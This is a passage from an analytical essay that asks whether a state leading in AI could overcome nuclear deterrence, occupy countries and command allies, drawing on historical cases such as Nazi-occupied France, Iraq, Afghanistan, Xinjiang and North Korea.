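Coercion works best if the rival thinks each demand could be the last. Suppose the rival loses 5 units of value with each concession and would rather risk war than lose more than 20. It should give in to a single demand. But if it expects each concession to bring another demand with probability q, its expected loss from always conceding is 5/(1 − q). That is 10 if q is 0.5 but 25 if q is 0.8, in which case the rival should refuse the first demand.

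Hitler's demands in the 1930s had this effect. Britain and France accepted his remilitarization of the Rhineland, his annexation of Austria and his seizure of the Sudetenland. In March 1939 he took Prague, which ended any hope that he would stop, and within three weeks Britain promised to defend Poland. Nobody had nuclear weapons then, but a nuclear power would have at least as much reason to consider what demands might come next.

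Another problem, according to the essay, is that nobody can tell in advance which demand will provoke a violent response. That may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honor. A leader might absorb a great deal of harm without reacting and then respond violently to a minor provocation. An AI that understood the rival's leaders very well could reduce this risk, but nobody could find the exact limit without crossing it.

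### Waiting for the weaker side to decline

The slowest way around a nuclear deterrent is to grow until the rival can no longer keep up. The essay's precedent is the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated militarily. An expensive arms race with the richer United States added to the economic pressure that contributed to the Soviet collapse.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. The Soviet collapse took more than four decades and owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and to nationalism in the republics. It freed Eastern Europe, an enormous gain for the West, but it did not give the United States lasting influence over Russia, which kept its nuclear weapons and later invaded Ukraine.

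North Korea is a better test of how poverty affects a nuclear state. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea have a combined economic advantage over North Korea of about 1,000 to one but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, but the government still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

China's own AI industry would be its best protection against this kind of decline. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia would fare much worse. If American and Chinese factories began to replicate themselves, Russia's oil, gas and arms exports would matter less and less, and it would have little left to bargain with except nuclear threats. The essay predicts that economic decline would eventually turn the smaller nuclear powers, which often depend on imports, into vassals. It cites China's control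 over North Korea's coal and food as an example of a large neighbor's influence.

The essay overstates what economic dependence achieves. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and opposed its nuclear program, yet North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. China could have cut off food and fuel entirely, but it feared what would happen if its neighbor collapsed. The category of small nuclear powers is also very broad, since it includes Britain and France, which are American allies, and India, which has more people than China.

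### Winning, occupying and being obeyed

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a leader with much better forces could probably defeat many of them quickly. The United States has already done this without advanced AI. Its forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in March 2003. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost their last major city two months after American bombing began in October 2001.

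Occupying the two countries took far longer. The United States kept troops in Iraq until 2011 and had to send some back three years later. Iraq's elected government survived but built close ties with Iran, America's main enemy in the region. In Afghanistan, the Taliban fought for 20 years and retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops left.

Weisiger concludes that a lack of military capacity was not the reason the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on either country. He expects that AGI would not solve this problem and might worsen it by strengthening nationalist resistance. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. Even a reliable nuclear monopoly might therefore be of little use in everyday disputes.

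The best evidence that superiority can bring political control comes from the political scientist Peter Liberman's 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?* He studied occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, and found that a ruthless conqueror can often extract much more than it spends on control. French payments to Germany peaked in 1943 at about half of France's national output. Germany had only about 3,000 police in occupied France in 1942 and relied on roughly 100,000 French police to do most of the policing.

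Liberman argues that modern societies can be easier to exploit than poor ones. They have more for an occupier to take, and their railways, records and telephones help the occupier as much as the residents. People with jobs and homes also have a lot to lose by resisting.

His cases are consistent with the American failures because the occupiers wanted different things. Germany wanted coal, trucks and labor, and was willing to shoot hostages to get them. The United States wanted Iraqis and Afghans to support a new political system, and it could not force them to. Nazi rule in France also lasted only four years, and many young Frenchmen fled to join the resistance when Germany began to draft them to work in its factories. A state with an AI lead would therefore find it easier to loot an industrial country than to reform one, provided it was willing to be very brutal.

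### Twenty security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants

In 1995 James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, compared the size of security forces in past conflicts with the populations they had to control. In difficult cases such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, the forces had about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Military planners adopted this ratio as a rule of thumb.

Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so under the rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, the occupier needed 500,000. That is more than today's entire active-duty US Army of about 450,000 soldiers. If each soldier could spend only one year in three abroad, the occupier would need 1.5 million. The coalition had about a third of the 500,000, and it soon disbanded the Iraqi army, which might have supplied many of the rest.

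| Occupation | Foreign troops per 1,000 inhabitants, early on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | 5–6 | Almost no violent resistance |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 20 | Few attacks on the troops |
| Afghanistan, 2002 | Under 1 | The Taliban regrouped |
| Iraq, 2003 | 7 | Insurgency and civil war |

The occupation of Japan had fewer troops per inhabitant than the occupation of Iraq and met much less violence. Japan's emperor had announced the surrender himself, and its civil servants and police stayed at work under American orders. The rule is therefore a poor guide to how many troops an occupation will need. An occupation needs far fewer than the rule suggests if local officials cooperate, and may need more if nearly everybody wants to resist.

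AI could do much of what occupation troops do. Drones can watch roads, robots can guard power stations, and software can compare faces with a list of suspects. If machines did 80 percent of the work, occupying a country of 25 million would take 100,000 people instead of 500,000. The remaining work would include settling disputes, recruiting informants and deciding whom to trust.

The Chinese region of Xinjiang gives some idea of what surveillance adds. It also has about 25 million people, and its government built one of the most intensive surveillance systems in the world, with facial recognition, phone inspections and software that flagged suspicious behavior. The government still needed many police, and the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after August 2016. It also detained perhaps a million people. Attacks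 largely stopped, so the campaign shows that a state can suppress resistance this way if it is willing to be this cruel. But China had governed Xinjiang for almost 70 years, and nobody was supplying its opponents with weapons. People also had to act on the system's alerts, which robots might eventually do.

Mistakes in identifying insurgents hurt an occupier that wants public support. Suppose one inhabitant in 1,000 is an insurgent, and the AI wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a country of 25 million, it would flag about 250,000 innocent people and at most 25,000 insurgents. Arresting everyone flagged could create more insurgents than it removed.

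Robots might matter most by making an occupier willing to stay longer. The United States lost about 58,000 service members in Vietnam and 2,400 in Afghanistan, and in both countries its enemies could expect it to tire of the war before they did. Winter-Levy cites both defeats as evidence that technological dominance does not bring political dominance. Few of the occupier's people would die in a robot occupation, and a very rich country might hardly notice the expense, so its enemies could no longer count on outlasting it. The occupier still might not be able to create a government that people would obey without the robots there, but it might never have to withdraw them.

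### Rulers who no longer need consent

Rulers have usually needed the people they rule to keep working. In occupied France, Germany depended on French railway workers, who could work slowly, sabotage trains or pass information to the Allies. In Iran in 1978, striking oil workers stopped the country's exports, and the Shah's large, well-armed army could not run the oil fields without them. The strike helped to bring down the Shah within months.

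Binder argues that full automation would remove this kind of power. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and automation "could make every state a petrostate". The strike would have achieved nothing if robots had run Iran's oil fields.

The best answer to Weisiger's point about Iraq and Afghanistan is that a conqueror with an automated economy might want only land, minerals and energy, which it could take without persuading anyone to work, pay taxes or vote. It would need to keep people away from the mines, but that is much easier than enforcing loyalty. It would have physical control of the country but little political control over its people, and little economic reason to keep them alive and well.

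Automation could affect bargaining between nuclear powers. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author suggests that a state that no longer needed its civilians would have less reason to protect them, and might take greater risks in a crisis. Its N in the earlier calculation would be lower. To take those risks, its leaders would also have to feel safe themselves, and they might still care about their people for other reasons. Binder does not think any of this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

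### What allies and neutral states do

When one power pulls ahead, other states can join forces against it, side with it or try to stay out. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will usually join forces, because an unchecked power could turn on any of them. Stephen Walt refined this theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats more than against strength alone, and that a country seems more threatening if it is nearby, has strong offensive forces and appears aggressive.

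Walt's version fits the years after the Soviet collapse better. The United States was far stronger than any other country, yet no great-power alliance formed against it for many years. It was an ocean away from most other powers, and most of its allies did not expect it to invade them. William Wohlforth offered another explanation in 1999, that the American lead was too large to balance.

An AI lead could make both explanations apply, first one and then the other. Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and ten other states have 6 each. Any seven of them have a combined strength of 42, enough to outweigh the leader, but each will hesitate to join unless it expects six others to join too. If the leader grows to 150 while the others grow to 8 each, all ten together have only 80. States that fear the leader therefore have to act while they can still outweigh it, and the leader can delay them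 by offering a few of them good terms. Once they have missed the chance, each has a reason to make its own deal before the others do.

Even friendly states can refuse to help. In March 2003 Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and an American division had to enter from the south instead. A country leading in AI would need much more from its partners. The United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and on Japanese and South Korean shipyards, so allies that feared American domination could slow it down without joining China. Neutral countries could buy AI from both sides, as India bought Russian oil while strengthening its ties with Washington.

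Some states would consider building their own nuclear weapons. North Korea has shown how much protection even a small arsenal gives a poor country, and in recent polls around 70 percent or more of South Koreans have said they want their country to have one. A leading state with excellent intelligence might discover such a program early and bomb it, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It would find it much harder to bomb an ally whose shipyards it needed.
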